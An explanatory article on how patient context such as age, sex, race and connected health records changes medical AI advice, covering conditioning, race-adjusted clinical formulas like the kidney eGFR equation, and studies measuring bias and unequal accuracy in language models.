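# How patient context changes medical AI advice, and how bias and unequal accuracy are measured

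## What is patient context, and how does it reach a medical AI system?

Medical AI systems answer patients' and clinicians' questions about symptoms, tests and treatments. Most of the newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in text. The answers depend on the present complaint and findings, and also on patient context, which is anything else the system receives about the patient or the population it serves. Patient context includes age, sex, race, income, past illnesses and current medicines. Doctors collect much of this information because good advice depends on it, but the same details can also change a system's advice when they have no bearing on the illness.

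A patient might type this into a chatbot: "I'm 45. For two hours I've had a tight feeling in the middle of my chest that comes and goes. What should I do?" The age is already context, so it stays fixed and only what follows varies.

| The patient adds | Kind of context | What a doctor would get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None beyond age | Nothing further |
| "I'm a Black woman." | Explicit label | Sex and race, in so many words |
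| "Thanks, Latoya Washington" | Indirect cue | A guess at sex and race, neither of them stated |
| "I've had type 2 diabetes for ten years." | Past diagnosis | A known risk factor for heart disease |

In all four cases, the right advice is to get emergency help, because nobody can rule out a heart attack from a typed description. Diabetes is a reason to give that advice more firmly, but the name signed on the message shouldn't change it. If a chatbot sent the unsigned writer to hospital and told Latoya Washington to rest, the difference would have no medical justification. A past diagnosis can also mislead a system. If the patient had mentioned panic disorder instead of diabetes, the system might have attributed the tightness to anxiety, though people with panic disorder have heart attacks too.

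A vignette is a short written case that researchers use to test clinicians or models. It can state a group attribute directly with an explicit label, or suggest it with an indirect cue, such as a name, a dialect or an address. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one vignette that differ only in the attribute being tested. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) includes 123 such pairs of questions written by hand and 200 more produced with an LLM. The questions in each pair differ in a marker of identity, such as race or income, or in other context, such as where the person lives.

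Explicit labels are easy to build. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) puts a demographic phrase in front of unchanged clinical facts. Cues are harder to interpret, since a name like Latoya Washington may suggest sex, race, generation and social class, and a changed answer does not show which of them caused the change. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) gofurther and uses whole cases retold as different patients might tell them. A retelling can easily omit a symptom, so the study includes a separate check that the clinical facts were preserved.

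### Four routes into the system

The most obvious way patient context reaches a medical AI system is through the user's own words. People leave things out, often because they do not know what matters. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, Benton (2026) interviewed Jordan Dale, the hospital's chief health AI officer, about why AI answers fall short when patients omit context. Developers have tried to address this by training models to ask for it. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians grading answers look for faults such as failing to seek further context from the user. Users also reveal things unintentionally through their spelling, grammar and choice of words.

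Health records are the route that has changed most in 2026. On 7 January OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate area of its chatbot where a small group of early users could connect medical records and wellness apps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), context from ordinary chats, such as a recent house move, could inform a health conversation, but health information never passed back into those chats.

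More than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside the dedicated area, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the July announcement that opened the feature to adults across the United States. ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation, not just in that area, including when the user asks a question they would not think of as medical. For example, a food allergy in the record may affect a restaurant suggestion.

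Users have some control over the health information ChatGPT uses. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* explains how to review the list of conditions, medicines and family history, and set permissions. In July, ChatGPT asked for permission by default before using connected data. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which starts at "Allow low-risk actions", so users who keep the default will probably see fewer requests. Even with permission, ChatGPT uses connected data only when it is relevant, unless the user types "@Health" to request it. Two similar questions from the same person may therefore draw on different amounts of their record.

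Comparable products take in much the same material, with some additions:

- Anthropic began letting paying US subscribers connect lab results and health records to its Claude models in January 2026.
- Amazon offers an assistant called Health AI that can read medical records and also relevant purchases, such as vitamins or a blood pressure monitor. The company's own example is a patient with asthma who develops a cough in flu season: the assistant takes the diagnosis, medicines and past flare-ups into account and asks follow-up questions to tell a routine problem from a serious one.
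- Google moved its Health Coach out of preview in May. It combines sleep and fitness data with menstrual cycle tracking, location and local weather, and with medical records in the United States.
- Apple released a research app in November with a health chatbot that can use the phone's health data and records if the participant agrees, as ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) reported.

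Clinicians also have a version of this route. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a link to Epic, a widely used electronic health record system. A doctor can ask what has changed since the last visit and get a summary from the chart. The patient doesn't write anything, so the context is whatever the doctor's colleagues have recorded over the years.

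Records go out of date. A medication list may still include a drug long after the patient has stopped taking it, so OpenAI tells users to check the list and correct it. The context can also be about the wrong person, as when a father asks about his daughter's cough from an account that holds his own asthma history. OpenAI recommends a separate account or an isolated project for such questions.

Stored memory carries context from one conversation into the next. ChatGPT does not form memories directly from synced records, but a conversation that uses those records can create them. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* describes a Health Profile, which is more visible to the user and holds details such as age, sex, medical history and goals. If a user with a history of migraine asks about a headache, the assistant may take that history into account. Copilot Health keeps the profile but does not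 store connected records, which it consults during the conversation. Memory works silently, so someone who mentioned a pregnancy in March may ask about a painkiller in December without thinking about what the system still has on file.

The remaining route is an instruction from the developer. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before every conversation and that users usually do not see. A prompt such as "you advise people with diabetes" describes a population that the user may not belong to. If a diabetic man's wife uses the same app to ask about her own chest pain, she may get an answer meant for him. Instructions can also try to remove context. One of the prompts in *Same Illness, Different Voice* begins, "Ignore how the patient describes their symptoms." An instruction can also affect how the model treats the patient without naming any group.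 *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) compares prompts that differ by a single added sentence. It uses "demographic injection" to refer to cases where the model assigns the patient an attribute that nobody stated.

### What conditioning means

The software around the model combines the developer's instruction, any memories, the relevant parts of the record and the user's message into one input, and the model computes its answer from all of it.

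It does this a token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. Write x for the input and a for an answer made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

P(a | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × P(a₃ | x, a₁, a₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Many wordings can express the same recommendation, so the probability of a recommendation R is the sum of P(a | x) over all the answers that recommend R. Adding a piece of context, c, may change every term in the product, and P(R | x) becomes P(R | x, c). Conditioning here means only that added text changes the probability the model gives each recommendation, without any retraining.

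Some invented numbers for the chest pain message may help.

| Added context | Emergency care now | See a doctor this week | Rest at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Panic disorder | 45% | 40% | 15% |

Emergency care is the most likely advice in every row, but with panic disorder in the input, more than half of all answers would fail to send the patient to hospital. A tester who looked only at the most likely answer would conclude that the diagnosis made no difference. Chatbots commonly pick each token at random according to its probability, so even the message without context would get different advice on different runs. The noise floor is the share of identical repeats in which the recommendation changes. To show that context has an effect, a tester must find that adding it changes the recommendation more often than that.

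These percentages describe how likely the model is to write a piece of advice, so 85% for emergency care does not mean an 85% chance of a heart attack. A doctor who learns of the patient's diabetes revises the odds of heart disease using evidence about how often diabetics have it. The model's probabilities shift because of patterns in its training text, which reflect medical evidence but also habit, prejudice and accident, so its shift may agree with the doctor's but is not guaranteed to.

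Nor does leaving context out produce a neutral answer. If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent with one another, its answer to the bare message would be an average over all the patients who might have sent it:

P(R | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(R | x, c)

The sum runs over the possible contexts c, each weighted by its probability given the message. Real models need not follow this formula exactly, but it shows why a patient's sex can still affect the answer when the message doesn't mention it. An answer that suits the average sender can be quite wrong for the actual one. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "contextual error" for output that looks appropriate but is flawed because context was missing or misunderstood.

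"Patient-population conditioning" describes this effect when the added text is about the patient or the population served. The phrase does not name a special technique or a setting that someone could switch off. Published work uses similar wording. Li and colleagues describe outputs as "conditioned on" patient features, and *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) calls the use of demographic details in a model's input "demographic conditioning".

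### Three separate harms

People use the word "bias" for at least three problems, and a medical AI system can have any one of them without the others.

A system makes an unjustified change of recommendation when its advice varies with a group attribute and no evidence about risk, physiology or need supports the difference. For example, a doctor may reasonably start treating moderate depression with either talking therapy or medication. Suppose a chatbot suggests therapy to white patients and medication to Black patients who describe the same symptoms and state no preference. An examiner would mark every answer correct, so accuracy would be equal for both groups. The wording might also be faultless, but the recommended treatment would still depend on race.

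Unequal accuracy means that the system is right more often for one group than for another. For example, a chatbot might give everyone the same poor advice about the pain crises of sickle cell disease. The advice would contain no stereotypes, and changing the patient's race in the message would not change it. But because most Americans with sickle cell disease are Black, Black patients would receive most of the poor advice.

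Stereotyped content depends on what the text attributes to the patient. Pfohl and colleagues give the example of a question about a "strong" person from a particular group who chooses an unmedicated birth, and an answer that uses a stereotypical term for such people. The rest of the medical guidance could be entirely correct and the same as any other patient would receive.

The harms often occur together. In another of Pfohl and colleagues' examples, a system answers a question about malaria well for one group but refuses to answer or answers badly for another, which is both a change of advice and a loss of accuracy. Some of the six categories in their scheme, such as failing to correct a question that rests on a prejudiced premise, do not fit neatly under any of the three harms.

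Some evaluations do not separate the harms. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical LLMs, uses a single yes, maybe or no item to record whether an answer contains demographic bias, stereotyping, or advice that may be inapplicable or unsafe for relevant groups. That is reasonable for screening large numbers of answers, but a developer can learn little from a "yes" about what to repair. Counterfactual pairs would expose the depression chatbot but miss the sickle cell one. Finding the sickle cell failure requires real or realistic cases from each group, with known correct answers, and finding the remark about the "strong" patient requires someone to read the text.

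## When should sex, age, ancestry or race change medical advice?

Two patients with the same complaint may need different advice, so a system that gave everyone the same advice would sometimes harm them. Giving groups different advice is clinically justified when evidence about the patients' risk, physiology or needs supports it. The clearest examples involve drugs.

According to PrescriberPoint's *Lisinopril Prescribing Information*, doctors should stop lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine, as soon as they detect a pregnancy. In the second and third trimesters it reduces the fetus's kidney function, and the baby may have an underdeveloped skull, suffer kidney failure or die. An answer about lisinopril must therefore change when the patient writes "I'm 20 weeks pregnant". Being a woman is a much weaker reason to change the answer, because a woman of 70 will not be pregnant and a woman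 of 30 may or may not be. The system should ask the younger woman whether she is pregnant.

Sex itself affects the dose of zolpidem, the sleeping pill sold as Ambien, because women clear the drug from the blood more slowly than men. Enough can remain the next morning to make driving dangerous. The label text in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Ambien (Zolpidem Tartrate)* recommends a first dose of 5 mg for women and either 5 or 10 mg for men. The women's dose was 10 mg until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told manufacturers to halve it. Patient Care Online reported that the FDA also wanted doctors to consider the lower dose for men, since it would work for many of them. A chatbot could therefore start both sexes on 5 mg and follow current guidance, but starting everyone on 10 mg would give women twice their recommended first dose.

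Patients' circumstances can also justify different advice. Someone who lives three hours from a hospital should call for help sooner, and someone who pays for their own medicines may do better on a cheap generic than on a brand they have to ration. These circumstances should change how patients get good care without lowering its standard. If a scan is the right next step for a patient with a low income, the advice should still recommend it and mention a cheaper clinic. Advice should be adjusted for such a problem only if the patient has mentioned it, because a name or a postcode doesn't show that someone can't pay.

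### When the risk differs before the test

Some diseases are more common in one group than in another, and this changes what a test result means. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity, so it comes back positive in 90% of people who have the disease, and 90% specificity, so it comes back negative in 90% of people who don't. The prior risk, p, is the patient's chance of having the disease before the test. The chance after a positive result is:

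P(disease | positive) = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The sum is easier to follow with 1,000 patients in each group.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Prior risk 10% | Prior risk 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Have it and test positive | 90 | 18 |
| Don't have it but test positive | 90 | 98 |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 90 of 180, or 50% | 18 of 116, or about 15.5% |
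| Chance of disease after a negative result | 10 of 820, or about 1.2% | 2 of 884, or about 0.2% |

A doctor might reasonably send a patient from one group for a biopsy and repeat a test on a patient from another. Age often changes medical advice in this way. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national screening advice, lowered the starting age for colorectal cancer screening from 50 to 45 because more cancers were appearing in younger adults.

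A difference in risk should change the advice only if it moves the patient's risk across the threshold for a different decision. Heart attacks are less common in 45-year-old women than in 45-year-old men, but if a 45-year-old woman has had chest tightness for two hours, her risk is still far above the level at which anyone should call an ambulance.

The calculation also depends on an accurate prior risk. Recorded rates count only diagnosed disease, and doctors don't look equally hard for it in every group. TechTarget's *Medical testing inequities contribute to racial bias in AI* describes research in which Black patients were significantly less likely than white patients to get tests for severe conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose the true risk of a disease is 10% in two groups, but doctors find only one in five cases in the second, so its recorded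 rate is 2%. A system trained on those records would estimate a 15.5% chance of disease after a positive result, when the true chance is 50%. If the system then advised against follow-up, fewer of these patients would get a diagnosis, and the next set of records would seem to confirm the low rate.

Even a correct disease rate for a group can mislead when the patient's findings already account for the risk. Suppose a disease affects 19% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers in both group A and group B. Half of group A smokes, but only one in eighteen people in group B does, so the overall rates are 10% and 2%. Group membership therefore helps estimate a patient's risk if nobody knows whether she smokes. Once a patient from group A says she has never smoked, her risk is 1%, the same as a non-smoker's in group B. Raising it because of her group would count smoking twice. If D is the disease, x the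 findings and g the group, g adds information only if P(D | x, g) differs from P(D | x).

### Race as a stand-in

In medical decisions, race usually stands in for a factor that nobody has measured. For the epilepsy drug carbamazepine, that factor is a gene variant, HLA-B*15:02. Carriers who take the drug have a much higher risk of Stevens–Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis, potentially fatal reactions in which the skin blisters and peels. The variant is common in parts of Southeast Asia and very rare in people of European descent. Under the US label, doctors should therefore test patients from at-risk populations before the first dose and avoid the drug in carriers unless the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.

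Ancestry helps decide who gets the test, and the result then replaces ancestry as the basis for advice. A Thai patient who tests negative has no more reason to avoid carbamazepine because of this variant than a Swedish patient who tests negative, and a positive result is equally serious in patients of either ancestry. Severe reactions can still occur in people without the variant. The category "Asian" would be a poor guide to who needs the test because it groups people from Thailand and Malaysia, where carriers are common, with people from Japan and Korea, where fewer than one in a hundred carry the variant. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from a US health policy organisation, says more generally that genetic ancestry correlates poorly with commonly used racial categories.

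The kidney formula did something different, because it used race in place of a measurement and never replaced it. Doctors judge kidney function by how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring this directly is laborious, so laboratories calculate an estimate, the eGFR, from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. For years many of them used the 2009 CKD-EPI equation:

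eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

S is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. The constants κ and α are 0.7 and −0.329 for women and 0.9 and −0.411 for men. The final factor is a race adjustment, which raised the estimate by 15.9% for every patient recorded as Black.

Laboratories that multiplied a Black patient's eGFR by 1.159 reported an unadjusted result of 18 as about 20.9. US patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR is 20 or below. A white man with an eGFR of 18 therefore qualified, but a Black man of the same age with the same creatinine did not qualify until his unadjusted eGFR fell to about 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159).

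This kind of adjustment dates from 1999. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces it to studies with small numbers of Black patients and a false theory about differences in creatinine levels. Even if the average difference in those studies was real, muscle and diet vary widely within any racial group, and the formula applied the same 15.9% adjustment to all Black patients.

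In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new CKD-EPI equation for estimating kidney function that uses only creatinine, age and sex, as ConsultantLive reported. Its developers removed race and refitted the other terms. The new equation still isn't equally accurate for everyone, because on average it slightly underestimates measured kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in other patients. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces this difference.

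Transplant officials also tried to undo some of the harm. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US waiting list, banned race-based formulas in July 2022 and began backdating waiting times in January 2023, according to SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant recipients. Under OPTN (2025), a Black candidate qualifies for backdating if old records show an eGFR above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race term.

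In a study of 181,314 transplant candidates, summarised by HealthDay, 21,119 had received waiting-time credit by June 2025. The median credit was 1.7 years, compared with a usual wait of three to five years. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy began and then levelled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. The study compares the periods before and after the policy, so other events in early 2023 could have contributed. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some may have had no earlier test results because doctors diagnosed them only when their kidneys failed, and some hospitals had more staff than others to search old files.

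*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates of kidney function in decisions about medicines, many of which need a lower dose when the kidneys are weak. An estimate that is too low gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a pharmacist to give too small a dose. LLMs may still apply the old equation because their training text contains both.

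### Should a formula ever include race?

The kidney equation was one of 13 tools that Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones criticised in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They argued that many race-adjusted tools could direct attention and resources towards white patients. A statistical link between race and illness may come from poverty, poor care or discrimination, and a formula that treats the link as biological builds the effects of those conditions into later patients' treatment. They proposed that anyone defending an adjustment should show solid evidence, a plausible cause, and reason to think that using it would reduce health inequality. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have given up race-based tools.

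But some race adjustments can lead to more treatment. KFF lists a heart disease calculator that gave Black patients a higher ten-year risk than other patients with equivalent risk factors, which could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. Whether the extra prescriptions are overtreatment or needed prevention depends on whether the higher risk is real.

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) describes a case where leaving race out appears to do harm. The study examined colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Doctors ask about family history because a relative's cancer normally raises a person's own risk. Black participants developed the disease slightly more often than white participants over ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), yet fewer reported an affected relative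 (5.9% against 8.4%) and more did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98).

The researchers then built two risk models. One ignored race, and the other let both the baseline risk and the weight of family history vary with it:

log odds of cancer = other risk factors + b₁F + b₂B + b₃FB

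Compared with white participants who reported no family history, the odds were 1.80 times as high for white participants who reported one and about 1.4 times as high for Black participants, whether or not they reported one. Reporting no family history was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for Black participants than for white participants. The race-blind model could not account for this difference and underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race to the model raised the Black share of the half of the cohort with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could give more Black patients access to screening.

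Adding race helped the model estimate each group's overall level of risk correctly, but it hardly improved the model's ability to rank patients. The chance that the model ranked a Black participant who developed cancer above one who did not rose from 60.8% to 61.1%.

Unreported family histories probably explain only part of the result. If one in ten Black participants who reported no family history really had one, an odds ratio of 1.74 would fall only to about 1.62, still far above 0.98. Zink and colleagues accept that other statistical effects may contribute, and their results persisted when they controlled for education, income and insurance. So there is good evidence that race was informative in these data, but weaker evidence about what it was a proxy for.

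Opponents of race adjustment, such as the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), respond to the charge that removing race makes tools less precise by arguing that individual care should rest on the most relevant evidence-based factors instead of broad racial categories. In the colorectal case, that would mean taking better family histories. Zink and colleagues also want better data, but a patient deciding about screening this year has only the history already on file.

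*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2024) helps explain why the two sides often argue about different things. It separates four concerns: whether an algorithm includes race, whether its decisions affect groups unequally, whether its errors do, and whether the outcome it predicts is itself biased. The kidney and colorectal formulas both included race, but the first kept Black patients off a waiting list and the second put more of them forward for screening. Judging formulas only by whether they include race would miss that difference.

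### Can language models tell which differences matter?

An LLM has no race term that a developer could delete, so the question of whether race should change the advice comes up again in every answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, distinguish difference awareness, which means recognising differences between groups that matter, from contextual awareness, which means not inventing differences where there are none. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 favoured treating all groups the same and so did not test difference awareness.

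Tests that use counterfactual pairs can have the same weakness. Their flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's recommendation changes. If a tester counts every flip as a fault, the chatbot that starts everyone on 10 mg of zolpidem gets a perfect score.

The new benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer singles out one of two groups in half of each set and treats them the same in the other half. For example, one legal question asks whether a shop that bans headwear at work may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to accommodate religious dress, so the answer is different for each item. The letters below stand for the number of answers of each kind.

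| | Model picks group 1 | Model picks group 2 | Model treats them the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 is the right answer | A | B | C |
| The same treatment is right | D | E | F |

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware is the share of questions with a real difference between groups that the model answers correctly. CtxtAware is the number of correct distinctions divided by the total of correct and unwarranted distinctions. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 dosing questions where two groups need different doses and gets 600 right. On another 1,000 questions, where the doses should match, it makes a distinction 200 times. Its DiffAware score is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its CtxtAware score is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing would score about one third on both.

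Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on older fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased made their difference awareness worse in nearly every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but changed its answer to "neither" when told to be fair. The benchmark leaves out medical reasons for treating groups differently, so its scores don't measure how well a model doses zolpidem. The results are still a reason to be wary of a prompt that tells a medical chatbot to ignore sex.

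Zhang, Wang and colleagues dispute the explanation in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026). They argue that models can often recognise relevant differences, but default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out what a difference implies. To correct this, they have the model first decide whether group membership matters in the situation, and then answer the question. They tested this two-step method on ten models, using the four sets of Wang's questions about values rather than facts. It had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

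It also made models find differences that weren't there. The results for GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, show both effects. Each cell gives the percentage for a direct answer, then for the two-step method.

| Question set | DiffAware | CtxtAware | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 → 41.9 | 94.0 → 90.9 | 57.1 → 68.9 |
| Offensive phrases | 27.1 → 43.6 | 83.4 → 88.1 | 59.5 → 68.9 |
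| Affirmative action | 76.8 → 89.7 | 58.0 → 51.1 | 60.4 → 51.9 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 → 55.8 | 91.8 → 84.3 | 67.9 → 60.5 |

On the first two sets the model became more accurate overall, which is consistent with it having had the ability all along. On the last two it mostly drew more distinctions, both correct and incorrect, and accuracy fell. In the affirmative action set it decided that group membership mattered in 96.7% of the questions, but it actually mattered in half. Giving the model the correct decision at the first step raised accuracy on that set from 51.9% to 85.9%. On offensive phrases, accuracy was almost the same with a correct first step (69.0%) as with a deliberately wrong one (68.4%), so the final answer can't have depended much on the first step.

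Zhang and colleagues also looked inside seven of the models for neurons associated with each principle. In six of them, the neurons linked to equal treatment were the more active ones in over 70% of scenarios when the model answered directly, which fits their explanation. But the models could give only one token per answer, and a medical chatbot that reasons at length before it replies may behave differently.

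*Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) asks models whether a patient's gender is relevant or necessary for a diagnosis. An evaluator needs an independent way to decide which answers are right.

### A test for a justified difference

These questions apply to any difference in advice between two groups, whether a formula or a chatbot produced it.

1. **What does the attribute stand for?** It might be a pregnancy, slow clearance of a drug, a gene variant or a higher rate of disease. If nobody can name anything, the difference has no justification.
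2. **Can the system find that out directly?** If the patient can answer a question or take a test, the answer should replace the attribute. A guess about race or sex from someone's name is no substitute for asking.
3. **Does the attribute still predict the outcome once the other findings are in?** The evidence should come from data in which both groups had a fair chance of a diagnosis.
4. **Is the difference large enough to change the decision?** A small shift in risk rarely is.
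5. **What happens to patients for whom the attribute is misleading?** An adjustment that delays treatment needs stronger evidence than one that offers an extra test.
6. **Does current guidance support it?** The kidney multiplier was standard practice until 2021.

Suppose a Black patient in the United States tells a chatbot about sudden, severe pain in the back and legs. The cause could be sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black Americans than in other Americans. American hospitals screen newborns for the disease, and many adults who have it already know, so the chatbot should ask whether the patient has it. It would be better to ask everyone with this kind of pain, since the disease also occurs in people of Mediterranean, Middle Eastern and Indian descent. If the patient says no, the chatbot shouldn't assume they have the disease because they are Black.

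## Does patient context improve accuracy, and for which groups?

Giving a model the same cases with and without patient context is the most direct way to test whether context improves accuracy. The gain can be large when the model has little other information. *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy* used 138 picture quizzes from *Harrison's*, a standard textbook of internal medicine. From the image alone, ChatGPT gave the right diagnosis in 50.7% of cases, Gemini in 39.9% and DeepSeek in 30.4%. Adding a brief clinical history raised those figures to 80.4%, 72.5% and 75.4%, respectively. However, textbook authors write these histories so that a reader can solve the case, and real charts are rarely as helpful.

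*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* found a smaller gain, with context raising accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0% of 1,260 diagnoses. Context also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The models often relied more on the text than on the scan. Many of their explanations cited symptoms or demographic details, even vague ones, without mentioning anything in the image.

Patient context adds less when a radiologist has already described the scan in words. In *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a hospital team in Beijing, gave three models the written findings for 301 patients with liver, lung or breast disease. They then added the patient's complaint or history, followed by the laboratory results. For liver disease, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.3% and then 72.3%. For lung disease, DeepSeek-R1's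 accuracy rose from 68.5% to 76.1% with the complaint, then fell to 69.6% with the laboratory results. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but with about 100 patients per organ, the study could easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy* found a lower median accuracy in studies that gave GPT models the patient's history in text (52.3%) than in studies that left it out (61.7%). But the studies used different cases, and researchers may have supplied a history more often when the case was hard.

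*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of record that patients can now connect to a chatbot. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash answered 2,257 questions, each paired with a plausible patient from 1,945 anonymised US records. It answered each question once with no record, once with a summary of about 270 words (age, sex, race, diagnoses and medicines), and once with the full clinical notes, which averaged nearly 13,000 words.

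Clinicians who could see the whole record rated the answers to 95 of the questions on a scale from −1 to 1. Mean helpfulness rose from 0.13 with no record to 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes, so the short summary did about as well as the long notes. Agreement with medical consensus barely changed (0.90, 0.94 and 0.91), and the clinicians' ratings showed no significant change in accuracy or safety. Scores from an automated rater, which covered all the questions, did show gains in accuracy, but these were tiny, partly because the answers were nearly always sound even without the record.

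The record made answers fit the patient better. One question was about the significance of tachycardia, a fast heart rate, and the patient's record showed that hers was persistent and that she had also lost weight and was always tired. The answer without the record explained tachycardia correctly, but only the answer with it mentioned that her heart rate might be a clue to her other symptoms. Because the raters knew about those symptoms, general answers were bound to look less helpful to them than to someone who had not seen the chart.

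Giving the model patient records also caused errors that can't occur in a general answer. In answering a question about treating skin redness, the model considered only conditions in the patient's summary and did not tell her to see a doctor, which clinicians flagged as potentially harmful. It also made up mammogram results when a question asked about them and the summary didn't include them. Timing errors, such as treating a discontinued medicine as current, appeared in 2.8% of answers with the summary and 5.7% of those with the full notes.

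Context about the population a hospital serves can help too. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested LLMs on triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The model's urgency level matched the experts' for 52.0% of 580 patients at a Korean hospital. Adding 40 past cases from another hospital barely changed this figure (51.8%), but adding the 40 past cases most similar to the patient raised it to 71.8%.

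### When the added details are age, sex and race

The evidence that demographic details alone improve accuracy is weaker than the evidence for symptoms, diagnoses or similar cases. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 2,000 simulated patient questions about radiology reports, once from the report alone and once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance added. The extra details raised the odds of an inaccurate or incomplete answer by 11% (p = 0.044). If 9% of answers were poor without these details, about 9.9% would be poor with them.

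Shin and colleagues attribute the effect, which they call the "metadata paradox", to demographic stereotypes. The evidence for an effect is borderline, and its cause can't be determined from the odds ratio. Irrelevant text of any kind might have the same effect, and a version with equally irrelevant but non-demographic details would have helped to separate the two explanations.

There is more reason to include demographics in risk prediction, where age and ancestry are informative. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* tested how well models could predict type 2 diabetes from a patient's clinical notes. Adding demographic details to the prompt slightly improved the LLMs' accuracy, but the same details made two specialised neural networks perform worse.

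They then tested one LLM, Llama 3.1-8B, on patients from two hospitals, with and without demographics. The table shows its sensitivity gap for each group, meaning the percentage of future diabetes cases it caught in that group minus the percentage it caught in everyone else.

| Group | Private hospital, without → with demographics | Boston hospital, without → with demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +2 → +5 | −7 → −4 |
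| Black patients | +3 → +13 | −23 → −3 |
| White patients | −3 → −8 | +12 → −8 |
| Hispanic patients | −7 → −6 | +9 → +9 |
| Asian patients | Not included | +6 → +41 |

At the private hospital, adding demographics to the prompt widened the gaps by race and sex. In Boston, it nearly closed the gap for Black patients, reversed it for white patients and opened a very large one in favour of Asian patients. A developer who tested the prompt at only one hospital would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

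These numbers have several limitations. The Boston test set had 291 patients, few of them Asian, and 147 of the 291 developed diabetes. With demographics in the prompt, the model caught only 27% of those cases. The researchers had also matched patients with and without diabetes on age, gender and race, so the model couldn't tell them apart by these attributes alone. Matching makes comparisons between groups cleaner, but it may hide some of the benefit that demographics would bring among ordinary patients.

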